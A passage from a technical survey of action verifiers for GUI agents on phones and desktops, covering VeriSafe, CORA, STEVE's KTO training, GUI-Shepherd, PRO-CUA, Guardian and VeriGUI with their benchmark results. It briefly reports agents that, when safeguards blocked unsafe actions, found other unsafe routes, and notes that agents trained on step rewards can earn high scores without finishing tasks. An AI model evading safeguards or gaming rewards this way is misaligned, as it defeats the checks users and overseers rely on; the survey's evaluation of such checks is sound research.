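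VeriSafe's lead on short tasks is less certain than its lead on long ones. The March 2025 version of the paper describes reflection after the action as comparable to VeriSafe on the LlamaTouch tasks, but the slides show it 11 to 14 points behind. Both show a wide gap on the long tasks.

Reflection probably does worse on long tasks because it judges every step afresh. In the March version, reflection before the action raised false alarms on 60% of the correct long runs. If one flagged step is enough to flag a run, and the mistakes are independent, a false-alarm rate of q per step gives a rate of 1 − (1 − q)¹⁹ over 19 steps. This equals 60% when q is about 4.7%. A judge that accepts 95% of correct steps would therefore flag most correct runs of this length.

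VeriSafe translates the instruction only once, so its main source of error doesn't recur with each tap. But longer instructions need longer specifications, and its F1 also fell by five to seven points on the long tasks. Some translation errors are random. When Lee and colleagues repeated the whole process several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy on the 50 long cases rose to 96% without memory and 100% with it. Voting can't remove an error that the model makes every time, and each repetition requires more computation.

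The wrong cases in VeriSafe's evaluation favour a specification. Each contains a sensible run for a slightly different request, so the mismatch always concerns a detail in the instruction, which a specification is designed to record. A live agent may also make other mistakes, such as sending a message twice or changing a setting on the way to the right screen. A specification that covers only the requested result has no condition for these mistakes, and the 0.7% rate of missed errors doesn't apply to them.

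The test's even split between right and wrong cases also makes VeriSafe's flags look more trustworthy than they would be with an agent that is usually right. In the test, fewer than 3% of the flags were false alarms. If only 50 runs in 1,000 were wrong, VeriSafe at its best reported rates would catch nearly all 50, but it would also flag about 25 of the 950 correct runs, so about a third of its flags would be false alarms.

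Lee and colleagues also had to supply the app states by hand, because the LlamaTouch tasks use commercial apps whose source code they didn't have. They annotated the screens with the predicates and state changes that VeriSafe needed, which they regard as equivalent to building in the library. This does test the translation and the logic. But annotators who know the tasks can provide the states those tasks require, while a developer has to predict what users will ask for. The experiment also doesn't measure how often real triggers would report a change incorrectly.

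### Completing tasks that had failed

A more practical test used M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues released with AndroidWorld. Running on GPT-4o, M3A completed 10 of the 25 long tasks without a verifier. Lee and colleagues then ran the tasks again with each verifier attached. VeriSafe without memory helped M3A complete 9 of the 15 tasks it had failed, for a total of 19. VeriSafe with memory helped it complete 13 of them, for a total of 23. Neither form of reflection helped it complete any of the 15.

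Luck on the second attempt is an unlikely explanation, since the runs with reflection were second attempts too. Reflection often gave M3A misleading advice, and sometimes flagged an action, then approved it when the agent tried again. VeriSafe's hard feedback, by contrast, identifies the failed condition and stays the same until the agent meets that condition. The two tasks that VeriSafe with memory couldn't rescue involved unusual app designs. For example, a clock app took hours, minutes and seconds as one string of digits, so feedback about the separate values didn't help much.

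However, the 13 rescues can't all count as a benefit of checking. In one task, M3A had to upvote a comment on Reddit. Without feedback, it lost track of what it had done and kept switching the vote on and off. The roadmap helped with planning and memory by showing that the upvote condition was already met, and M3A completed the task. V-Droid's success rate also depended heavily on its written summaries, so a good record of progress could plausibly account for much of VeriSafe's gain. The experiment didn't include an agent that received the roadmap without warnings or blocks, which would have separated the two effects. In the runs with memory, the roadmap also drew on a ready-made list of candidate predicates, which made it an even better guide.

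The feedback may still explain why blocking did so little harm here. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), describes a study of agents that carry out transactions through software tools. The safeguards in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An agent that learns which condition it failed to meet has less reason to look for a way around the block. The two studies' tasks and agents differ too much for the comparison to prove this.

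VeriSafe does most of its model work at the start of a task, so its cost and delay hardly grow with the number of steps. Lee and colleagues count this as one query per task, although the translation back into words and the comparison add more calls. Longer instructions raise the cost slightly because they produce longer specifications. A reflection agent, by contrast, makes an extra model call for every action, which roughly doubles the cost of running the GUI agent, and with M3A a task of more than ten steps could already cost over a dollar.

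### A wrong specification is enforced faithfully

Once the translation is complete, the specification is VeriSafe's only record of what the user meant, so VeriSafe enforces a mistaken condition just as it would a correct one. In the restaurant example, the instruction names no day, but the specification contains date = today. Although that is a reasonable reading, VeriSafe would block the right reservation and approve the wrong one if the user meant tomorrow.

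R₃ has a subtler fault in that, read literally, it holds as soon as the agent selects one time before 7 PM and finds it full. The agent could therefore stop after finding 18:30 full, and VeriSafe would count the task as complete even if a table were free at 18:00. The translation back into words would probably not expose the fault, because R₃ becomes something like "if R is not available today before 7 PM, the task is done", which sounds very close to the user's instruction.

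Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong predicate could halt a task the agent would otherwise have completed, whereas an agent given misleading advice by a reflection agent usually recovers within one to three actions. They saw no such halt in their 25 tasks, and they argue that preventing harmful actions justifies an occasional needless stop. The argument is convincing for a bank transfer but weaker for a search in Play Books. It also addresses only specifications that are too strict. A specification that is too loose lets a wrong action through without warning the user.

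Language models' translations into other formal languages give some reason for concern. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a general language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. VeriSafe's task is easier because its language is much smaller and the developer provides the vocabulary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open question whether such restrictions can make translations reliable enough for a meaningful guarantee.

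VeriSafe's 94.3% accuracy without memory is encouraging evidence on the question that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises, at least for requests like those tested.

Another safeguard, which VeriSafe lacks, is to show the conditions to the user. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TaskVM that displays the values the agent should establish and the facts it must leave unchanged. The user can edit both, and a separate verifier compares them with fresh screens before the system marks the task as complete. A user who saw "date: today" could correct it. The list of protected facts also covers side effects that VeriSafe's rules would omit, such as a change to a flight booking while the agent is moving a meeting. In an automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met more of these conditions than ordinary agents did, but used more computation. Its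 verifier also reads the screen after the agent has acted, so it loses VeriSafe's main advantage of checking an action before the agent takes it.

### Later systems that need no help from the app

No one appears to have independently replicated VeriSafe's results. Several later systems also check actions before executing them, but avoid VeriSafe's most demanding requirement, that every app's developer cooperate. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest using the state tracking already built into common app-building frameworks. They also consider letting a language model define the states, but warn that its mistakes could undermine the whole check.

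The requirement is hard to meet. Zhang, Li and Chen note that commercial apps don't expose their internal state, and they had to build 32 apps of their own to record what each action changed. Agents that work through software tools have a similar problem. For example, the rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refer to a tool's state only through functions that the tool's developers provide.

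Zhang and colleagues use their 32 apps only for training and testing. In use, their model MobileGrail judges an action from the screen, the last few steps and a running record of what the user has authorised. A version with about two billion parameters stopped 76.2% of violations in their test and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. The violations include attacks through on-screen text, so the figures aren't comparable with VeriSafe's, but they suggest how hard the problem is when the app reports nothing.

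Other systems replace the app's report. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to predict an action's consequences, which brings back the guesswork that VeriSafe's triggers remove. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) combines rule-based checks of the phone's system-level state with a language model that judges the context.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, credit VeriSafe with showing the promise of formal checks, but offer a statistical guarantee instead of a logical one. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. To set τ, they take n example actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and count k(τ), the number of harmful ones that the threshold would let through. They choose the highest τ for which

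(k(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept. With 999 examples and an α of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. If future actions resemble the examples, the expected share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is at most 1%. The guarantee needs neither a specification nor a developer's declarations, but it holds only on average. It can't establish that a particular reservation is for the right restaurant at the right time, which VeriSafe can do when its specification and the app's report are both correct.

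## STEVE judges the change of screen to train an agent

STEVE's verifier works from screenshots, so unlike VeriSafe, it doesn't need the app's developer to add code before it can check an action. It examines the screenshots only after the run is over. When Lu and colleagues built STEVE, most Windows agents used a large commercial model such as GPT-4o to plan and a second model to find buttons on the screen. The team built it to train one model with seven billion parameters to do both jobs.

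A small model can learn by copying people, but recordings of people at work are expensive. It can also learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward at the end of each task. Someone then has to write a program that tests each task for success, and existing desktop benchmarks supplied only about 200 such tasks. A reward at the end also doesn't show which steps helped. STEVE replaces the programs with a model that judges every step, so a new task needs only an instruction and a suitable starting state.

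### Producing the tasks and the runs

STEVE uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write new tasks by editing existing ones, such as renaming a file or copying everything in one folder to another. Each task comes with set-up commands that create folders, download documents or open programs, so that what the agent needs is in place before it starts. A second model, o1, checks that the task is feasible. This process produced over 4,000 tasks involving Windows settings, File Explorer, Windows apps and websites.

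The first runs came from an agent in which GPT-4o planned the actions and a grounding model located elements on the screen from descriptions such as "the Save button". Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned the grounding model on these runs until it could plan for itself. The resulting agent worked through the generated tasks in parallel copies of Windows. It made many mistakes, but STEVE can use those as well as the successes. The collection grew to 4,820 trajectories.

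### What the verifier looks for

GPT-4o receives the user's objective along with the two screens and the agent's reasoning and action. A red box marks where the agent clicked or typed. The prompt has GPT-4o first consider whether the agent's reading of the screen, its plan and its action make sense for the objective. If they do, GPT-4o checks whether the expected change followed and whether the agent clicked or typed in the right place.

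In one example in the prompt, the user wants to open example.txt. The agent finds the file in File Explorer and decides to double-click it, but the red box surrounds the "Pictures" folder, and the next screen shows that folder's contents. The step is harmful, but you couldn't tell from the agent's own words, because it wrote that it was double-clicking example.txt.

In a second example, the user wants the price of the latest iPhone on eBay. The search results are already on the screen, but the agent types "latest iPhone" into the search bar again. This step is harmful too, even if the typing works, because the agent should have opened a product page. By the same standard, the tap on Anna in the earlier texting example would be harmful.

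STEVE also counts a step as harmful if the agent's reasoning contains a mistake, even if the click was right. This strict rule suits the training, which adjusts the agent's whole response and not just the click. By contrast, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a verifier that sees the same two screens but relies mainly on the action when the agent's thought and action disagree.

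GPT-4o can answer "good", "neutral" or "harmful", and the prompt suggests answering "neutral" when unsure. Training uses only two labels, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they handle the neutral steps. This matters because counting pointless steps as good would teach the agent to repeat them. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave their human annotators an "unsure" button and discarded the steps marked with it.

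### Learning from steps that don't come in pairs

The simplest way to use the labels is to train the agent to imitate only the good steps, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The agent then learns nothing from the bad steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses bad examples, but each must be paired with a better response to the same prompt. A chatbot can easily answer the same question twice, but a Windows agent's action changes the computer, so trying a second action from the same state would mean restoring every file, window and setting. V-Droid can form pairs easily because it lists the possible actions for a screen and needs only a label for the right one. STEVE's verifier judges an action by its effect, and the agent carries out only one action at each step, so there is no second judged action to pair it with.

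Lu and colleagues therefore chose Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses labeled good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that, under this theory, people value an outcome relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. *KTO* (2024) introduced the method, which matched or outperformed methods that learn from preferences in the paper's experiments.

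KTO starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of a response:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the agent's input, y is its response, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. If r is 2, the new model is about 7.4 times as likely as the old one to give that response. With good and bad steps weighted equally, as in STEVE, the loss is

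L = 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good step

L = 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad step

The function σ is the logistic function from V-Droid's loss. The reference term z₀ estimates how far the model's responses in general have moved from the frozen copy's, and β controls how sharply the loss changes with r − z₀. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.1. If r is 2 and z₀ is 0.5, then β(r − z₀) is 0.15 and σ(0.15) is about 0.54. The loss is therefore about 0.46 if the step was good and 0.54 if it was bad. Training lowers the loss by making good steps more likely and bad steps less likely, relative to the overall shift that z₀ estimates.

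KTO also treats hard examples differently from V-Droid's loss, which corrects the model most strongly where it is most wrong. The slope of the KTO loss is steepest when r equals z₀ and flattens in both directions. When r and z₀ differ by 40, the slope is only about 7% of its maximum. A step that the model finds very hard to learn therefore has less influence on training, which helps if GPT-4o mislabeled it. KTO can also handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples, as *MR-Align* (2025) notes. Lu and colleagues needed this because their early agent performed poorly.

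### Twice as many tasks completed

On WindowsAgentArena, the agent trained with KTO completed twice as many tasks as the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the 2025 success rates overall and for four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Agent | Overall | Web browser | Windows system | Coding | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, supervised | 7.1% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 0% | 2.3% |
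| 7B model, KTO | 14.2% | 36.8% | 37.5% | 16.6% | 2.3% |
| Grounding model with GPT-4o planner | 23.0% | 52.4% | 45.8% | 20.8% | 4.6% |

The overall rates correspond to about 11, 22 and 35 of the 154 tasks. The small agent still scored lower than the two-part agent with GPT-4o, and KTO did not improve its results on office tasks.

The doubling is best read as evidence that learning from bad steps helps. In a separate experiment with 15,000 judged steps, half good and half bad, Lu and colleagues used only the good half for supervised training and both halves for KTO. If the agents in the table were also trained this way, the supervised agent learned only from steps that GPT-4o had accepted. The comparison would then show how much the rejected steps added, but not how much the filtering helped.

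Lu and colleagues trained the agent in three rounds, collecting new runs between them. An agent tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so running each improved version gave them different mistakes to train on. The success rate rose with each round, and by the third it averaged 46% on File Explorer tasks, 26% on browser tasks and 18% on VS Code tasks over five test runs. The browser figure is well below the 36.8% in the table, and Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap. The steady rise makes it credible that KTO helps, but exactly how much is uncertain.

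KTO also preserved the model's ability to find elements on the screen, which training for planning can damage. On ScreenSpot, a test with over 1,000 queries, the original grounding model located 82.2% of elements, compared with 80.5% after supervised training and 82.5% after KTO. For elements smaller than 50 pixels, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 61.2% with supervised training, but only to 65.3% with KTO. Lu and colleagues suggest that KTO teaches the agent to aim more precisely because it penalises stray clicks, such as the one on Pictures.

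No verifier runs when someone uses the trained agent, which keeps it fast and cheap. It takes 0.4 seconds per screen and costs an estimated $6 per 1,000 tasks, compared with 2.4 seconds and $430 for the version with a GPT-4o planner. The agent is prompted to check its progress and correct a misclick at the next step, but the same model does the checking, so if it clicks on Pictures and misses the mistake, no other component will catch it.

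### Why two screens are too few late in a task

To test the verifier, Lu and colleagues labelled a sample of trajectories by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with them on 92.3% of the good steps among the first seven. It became less accurate after step seven, which Lu and colleagues attribute to later steps depending on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent copies report.docx from one folder and, several steps later, pastes it into another. The screens before and after the paste show report.docx arriving in the right place, but not whether the agent copied this year's report or last year's, which had the same name. The verifier's only record of the earlier steps is the agent's written reasoning, which will also be wrong if the agent opened the wrong folder without realising it.

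The missing evidence may also come from later steps. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that a useful action may not show its value right away, and that successful runs can contain redundant actions. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the next screen often shows whether the agent carried out an action correctly, but that whether the action served its purpose may become clear only after further steps.

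Shang and colleagues' verifier therefore starts after the run ends and divides it into groups of consecutive steps toward the same subgoal. It scores each action in the context of its group, scores the group's contribution to the whole task, and multiplies the two scores. An action with a score of 0.8 in a group with a score of 0.4 gets 0.32. If the group did only harm, every action in it gets zero, even if the agent carried it out well.

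This method judged 81.3% of the steps correctly on a benchmark of human-labelled key steps from desktop runs. When Shang and colleagues replaced the groups with fixed windows of five screenshots, accuracy fell to 73.7%. Putting the whole run into one group gave 75.7%, so showing the verifier more of the run isn't enough. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they asked a model whether a whole run had succeeded. Its verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots from the run, even though the decisive one was always included. Their own verifier first turns the run into a written timeline, then examines one screenshot at a time.

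A stronger model hasn't removed the difficulty either. GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the same benchmark of key steps with one standard prompt and 74.9% with another, but the kind of mistake changed much more than the score. With the first prompt, it missed 38% of the wrong steps and flagged 8% of the right ones as wrong. With the second, it missed 14% of the wrong steps and flagged 35% of the right ones. The wording of a verifier's prompt can therefore determine whether an agent learns from too many bad examples or loses too many good ones.

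A verifier can also have high overall accuracy but detect errors poorly. Wan and colleagues collected human labels for 5,634 steps across 177 applications. Only about 500 of the steps were wrong, so a verifier that accepted everything would be about 91% accurate. The best verifier they tested found 43% of the wrong steps, and about half of its flags were false alarms. They had chosen runs whose outcome was hard to judge, so ordinary runs should be easier. But STEVE's figure of 92.3% covers only good steps, so it doesn't measure how many errors GPT-4o let through.

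Some later verifiers look beyond two screens, but Qian still compares only the screens before and after an action. Qian trains a vision model to detect the change directly instead of describing it in words.

### GUI-Shepherd and the quality of labels

Errors in STEVE's labels matter only if they affect the agent trained on them. In a similar test on phones, Chen and colleagues trained three verifiers on labels from different sources, then used each one to choose among an agent's proposed actions on AndroidWorld. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks without a verifier.

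| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the trained verifier | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Better labels coincided with better verifiers and more completed tasks. But the number of completed tasks ranged only from 39 to 42 out of 116, so the evidence linking label quality to the agent's success is weak. Chen and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of the labels from just 100 samples.

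People labeled all 52,000 steps in GUI-Shepherd's training set, and GPT-4o only wrote explanations. The finished verifier receives the instruction, the current screen and the action, but not the next screen, so like V-Droid, it has to predict whether an action will help. Leaving out the next screen gives up the direct evidence that STEVE relies on, but it lets the same verifier provide training rewards and check each action before the agent takes it in a live run.

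During training, GUI-Shepherd scores each step the agent takes, and reinforcement learning then favours the kinds of action that score well. This raised the agent's success rate from 32.8% to 40.5%. The rate reached 37.0% when training rewarded the agent only for finishing the task, and 37.9% when GUI-Shepherd chose among three proposed actions without further training of the agent. Half of the labelled steps came from AndroidWorld, so these gains may be smaller in unfamiliar apps.

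The lead over training with outcome rewards is only about four tasks. Sahu and Pandey (2026) warn in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* that single training runs can mislead. When they repeatedly trained an agent to correct particular mistakes, the results varied widely. If results varied as much as in their least stable setting, a single experiment would show a loss 33% to 44% of the time even when the true gain was 7.7 points, the size of GUI-Shepherd's.

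That warning is probably too severe for GUI-Shepherd, because an average over 116 tasks should vary less than success at one correction. Wan and colleagues trained several of their agents twice and found a standard deviation of about 2 points. If GUI-Shepherd's results varied by that much, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain of 7.7 points, but it could easily explain the lead of 3.5 points over outcome rewards.

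### PRO-CUA judges actions that nobody carries out

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) compares several actions from the same state without restoring a computer to that state. Its agent first works through tasks on live websites, and the system records the states it reaches. For each recorded state, the agent later proposes a set of new actions without executing them. A verifier sees the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screenshot with the proposed target marked, and gives each action a reward of 1 or 0.

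The marked target would reveal a click on Pictures. But the verifier doesn't see the next screen, so it has to predict the action's effect, as in a pre-action check. PRO-CUA, however, uses the verdict only for training.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for its group. If two of eight proposed actions earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the average is 0.25. The good actions are 0.75 above it and the bad ones 0.25 below, so training makes the good ones more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from that screen.

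This makes the verifier's strictness less important, provided it can tell better actions from worse ones. He and colleagues tried a lenient verifier, the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, which gave an average reward above 0.7. They also tried a stricter one, GPT-5-mini, which averaged about 0.5. The resulting agents completed 36.6% and 36.8% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. An agent rewarded for matching the actions of earlier successful runs completed 34.7%.

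All three of those agents learned only from situations in successful runs. Matching requires a known right answer, which a failed run doesn't supply, but a verifier can also judge actions in situations from failed runs. PRO-CUA uses situations from both successful and failed runs, which probably explains much of its further gain. The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter agent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rewards for matching | PRO-CUA |
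|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 27.5% | 34.7% | 42.4% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 18.1% | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 16.7% | 29.9% | 28.8% |

On the third benchmark, PRO-CUA had no advantage over matching, though a larger version of the agent led by two points. He and colleagues suggest that the gain was largest on WebVoyager because its websites most resemble those in the training tasks. GPT-5 judged whether each run had succeeded, so any errors it made affect all these figures.

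### Combining step rewards with a reward for the result

An agent trained only on step rewards could learn to take steps that the verifier scores highly without finishing the task. Wan and colleagues therefore add the average step score, with a weight of 2, to a score for the whole run. On tasks in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, this raised the trained agent's success rate from 33.6% to 38.8%. The method still gives every step in a run the same credit, so a good click in a poor run gets no more credit than a bad one.

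Shang and colleagues score each step separately and combine that score with the result of the run, so two clicks in the same run can push the training in different directions. Over three test runs on browser, presentation and spreadsheet tasks, their agent averaged 34.5%, compared with 30.4% for training on results alone and 22.6% before training. When they took the step scores from Wan and colleagues' verifier instead, the average was 31.4%. Both versions combined step scores with results in the same way, which suggests that most of the improvement over training on results alone comes from the quality of the step verdicts.

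## Detecting a wrong step during a run and recovering from it

Unlike STEVE, whose verdicts come too late to help the run they describe, Guardian uses information from a run to correct it while it is still going. Ran, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *Guardian* for feature-based testing of mobile apps. A tester describes an objective in words, such as switching off automatic downloads, and the program has to find the sequence of taps that achieves it. People otherwise write these tests by hand.

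### Guardian takes a withdrawn action off the list

Ran and colleagues found that language models had difficulty following specific testing instructions and replanning when new information arrived. Guardian handles both problems outside the model. It limits the list of actions the model may plan over, so the model can't choose one that the instructions forbid. It also checks whether information gathered during the run invalidates the earlier plan. If so, Guardian removes the invalidated actions from the list, restores the app to its state before those actions, and prompts the model for a new plan.

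Suppose the objective is to switch off automatic downloads in a podcast app. The home screen offers Library, Profile and Settings. The model plans to go through Profile to the Preferences page and change the option there. Both taps work, but Preferences contains only a language menu and some email options. Guardian then removes "tap Profile" from the actions available on the home screen, returns the app to that screen and asks the model again. The model now has to plan with only Library and Settings, and it finds the option under Settings.

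As with the two contacts called Ana, the mistake became visible only later in the run, so the check has to determine how far back it was made. If Guardian withdrew only the tap on Preferences, the model might try everything else under Profile. But if the download option were on another page under Profile, withdrawing the tap on Profile would remove the only correct route. A false alarm here can do more harm than an unnecessary press of Back, because it makes the right action unavailable.

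Running on ChatGPT, Guardian completed 28 of 58 tasks (48.3%) in 23 popular apps. On average, it got through 64.0% of each task. Its success rate was 154% higher than that of earlier approaches, which implies they completed about 11 tasks. These 2024 results reflect both strategies together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from going back and replanning.

In *Agent+P*, Ma, Xiao and Ye (2025) later tested Guardian on a different task, which was to find the privacy policy in each of AndroidWorld's apps. Guardian succeeded in 35% of them, averaging 12.3 steps and 128 seconds. OpenAI's computer-using agent succeeded in 60%, with half as many steps and in a quarter of the time. This is a narrow test, and the difference may come mostly from newer models taking fewer wrong steps in the first place.

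Agent+P adds a map of the app, and with it OpenAI's agent found every privacy policy. The system derives the map from the app's code, finds the shortest route to the target page and corrects the map when a tap leads somewhere unexpected. It also updates its choice of target page during the run. In 44 harder AndroidWorld tasks, it identified the right page 40 times at the first step and all 44 times by the fourth, which is direct evidence that information from a run can correct an earlier decision. The evidence that correcting the map helps is weaker, because the success rate without those corrections fell from 38.6% to 34.1%, a difference of two tasks.

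### Returning to an earlier screen without repeating the mistake

The simplest way to restore an earlier screen is to press Back. *LELANTE* (2025), another system for testing Android apps, lets its model do this. When the model detects a wrong step, it goes back and tries a different action, repeating this until it finds a route that works.

Going back a screen does not always restore the app's state. If the agent had changed the language under Preferences before noticing its mistake, pressing Back would probably leave the new language in place. A tester could reset the app and replay the steps before the mistake, but this takes longer, and some actions cannot be undone.

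An agent that returns to the earlier screen faces the same choice it got wrong the first time. Guardian prevents a repeat by removing the wrong action. V-Droid's reverse actions leave the wrong tap on the list of candidate actions, so the scorer has to reject it on the second visit. According to *BacktrackAgent*, Mobile-Agent-v2 replaces actions it judges wrong or ineffective and leaves them out of its history, so that later decisions don't build on them. However, the history then contains no warning against trying them again. BacktrackAgent shows the agent its earlier attempts at the current step so that it doesn't go back and forth forever.

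### Actions that the agent repeats without effect

An agent can also get stuck without leaving the right screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) classifies 31.0% of the failures it examined as defects of reasoning and planning, the largest group. Many of these agents run in a loop that never checks for progress. For example, the agent Windows-Use keeps typing into a field that has stopped responding.

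In another case, an agent opens a dropdown menu and takes a screenshot to see the options. The screenshot closes the menu, so the agent opens it again and repeats the same steps endlessly. A verifier that used only the screenshots would wrongly mark the click as failed, even though it opened the menu each time.

A program can detect some of these loops by counting identical actions, but some repetition is legitimate, such as pressing "+" three times to buy three apples. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) therefore uses several tiers of loop detection, the last of which is a separate model that reviews the run. This model is instructed not to recommend a particular next action, so the acting agent decides how to recover.

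Other systems try to prevent useless actions. The agent in *From UI to Code* (2026) examines mobile advertisements. Before the model chooses an action, a program removes elements that are hidden, off the screen or not clickable. If an action has no effect, feedback discourages the model from repeating it. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) checks before each part of a plan whether that part is still necessary, which could stop it from toggling a setting that is already correct.

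Sometimes an agent can't recover on its own. The browsing agent WebVoyager was searching for "cakes" when the website displayed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. The agent's tools didn't flag the CAPTCHA as a reason to stop, so it kept acting until it ran out of steps. Detecting the lack of progress would have saved those steps, but completing the search would probably have required a person.

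### VeriGUI predicts the effect of each action

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a phone agent, VeriGUI, to detect when an action has had no effect. VeriGUI writes a prediction of each action's effect and compares the next screen with it. The same model acts and checks, without a separate verifier. VeriGUI comes in versions with three and seven billion parameters.

At each step, the agent produces four things in order:

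1. Thinking, in which it examines the current screen and plans what to do.
2. Verification, a verdict on the previous action.
3. An action, such as a tap at particular coordinates.
4. An expected effect, which it will check at the next step.

The verdict is SUCCESS when the current screen matches the effect that the agent predicted one step earlier, and NO_CHANGE when it doesn't. After a NO_CHANGE verdict, the agent has to explain in its thinking stage why the action failed and plan a recovery.

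In one of the paper's examples, the agent's tap on "Add to Cart" lands just outside the button. The agent expected a confirmation but still sees the product page, so it concludes that its coordinates missed the button. It then taps 20 pixels higher and succeeds, whereas an agent without this check taps the same spot ten times.

STEVE's verifier compares two screenshots and also considers the user's objective. VeriGUI's verdict depends on the agent's own prediction, so a mistaken decision can pass if it has the expected result. For example, if an agent should tap Ana but taps Anna and predicts that Anna's conversation will open, the prediction comes true and the step passes. The check would expose the mistake only if the agent had meant to tap Ana and had named her in the prediction.

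### Training on invented failures

Like V-Droid, VeriGUI needs training examples of mistakes, but recorded demonstrations contain few. Zhang and colleagues create failures without running an app. They pair the screen from before a recorded action with an invented history in which the agent has just performed a wrong action. The screen shows no effect from that action, and the model learns to answer NO_CHANGE, diagnose the problem and give the correct action.

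GPT-4o invents the wrong actions used in training. They make up 30% of the training examples, and the rest are successful steps. Of the wrong actions, 30% are taps slightly off target, 25% are the wrong kind of action, such as a long press, and 20% are actions on the wrong element. Timing errors, such as waiting when the app needs input, make up 15%, and taps on an empty area make up 10%.

After the model has learned to imitate these examples, reinforcement learning rewards it for accurate verdicts. The rewards are unequal:

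| What happened | Agent's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked | SUCCESS | +1 |
| The action failed | NO_CHANGE | +1 |
| The action worked | NO_CHANGE (a false alarm) | −0.5 |
| The action failed | SUCCESS (a missed error) | −2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the −0.5 penalty a "miss", but their training algorithm applies it when the agent reports a failure after a successful action. They use "hallucination" for a success that the agent reports but that did not happen.

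Under these penalties, reporting a failure can earn more on average even when success is more likely. If the agent believes that the action failed with probability p, it earns an average of (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p for the verdict SUCCESS and p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5 for NO_CHANGE. The two are equal when p is one third, so an agent that maximised this reward would report a failure whenever it thought p was higher than that. With equal penalties, the threshold would be one half.

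The verdict is only one part of the total reward:

R = R_act + 0.5 R_eff + 0.5 R_ver

R_act is +1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one, and R_ver comes from the table. R_eff measures how closely the predicted effect matches GPT-4o's reference description, and it counts only if the action is right. With a similarity of 0.9, an agent that imagines success but still chooses the right next action gets 1 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.45. An agent that recognises the failure but then chooses the wrong action gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The reward therefore penalises imagined success heavily but gives more weight to the next action.

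### What the recovery rates measure

Zhang and colleagues test recovery with more cases of the same kind, in which the history contains a failed action and the screen hasn't changed. The loop rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeats the failed action, and the recovery rate is the share in which it gives the action from the original demonstration. The table also shows each agent's accuracy on ordinary steps from the same collection of tasks.

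| Agent | Right action on ordinary steps | Recovery rate | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 31.2% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 3B model trained on successes only | 42.6% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| 3B model trained on successes and failures | 41.7% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| VeriGUI-3B, after reinforcement learning | 46.6% | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 51.1% | 52.5% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.7% | 45.5% | 13.4% |
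| GPT-5.1 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 11.0% |

Training on successes alone made the model better at ordinary steps but worse after a failure, presumably because it had learned to assume that every action in its history had worked. Adding the invented failures raised the recovery rate by almost 16 points and barely changed performance on ordinary steps. VeriGUI recovers about as often as it gets an ordinary step right. Its training seems to have taught it to disregard a misleading history, but it still has to solve the original step.

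The remaining ablations, which remove or vary parts of the training, also show that the examples of failure account for most of the gain in recovery rate, and the unequal penalties for a small part. With failures in only 10% of the examples, the recovery rate was 30.3%, almost no better than with none. Raising the share from 30% to 50% brought no further improvement. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the action gave a recovery rate of 44.9%, no better than the imitation stage before it. Rewarding accurate verdicts added 3.2 points, and rewarding accurate predictions added another 3.0. No version learned from the failures without also writing verdicts, so it is unclear whether the explicit check is necessary.

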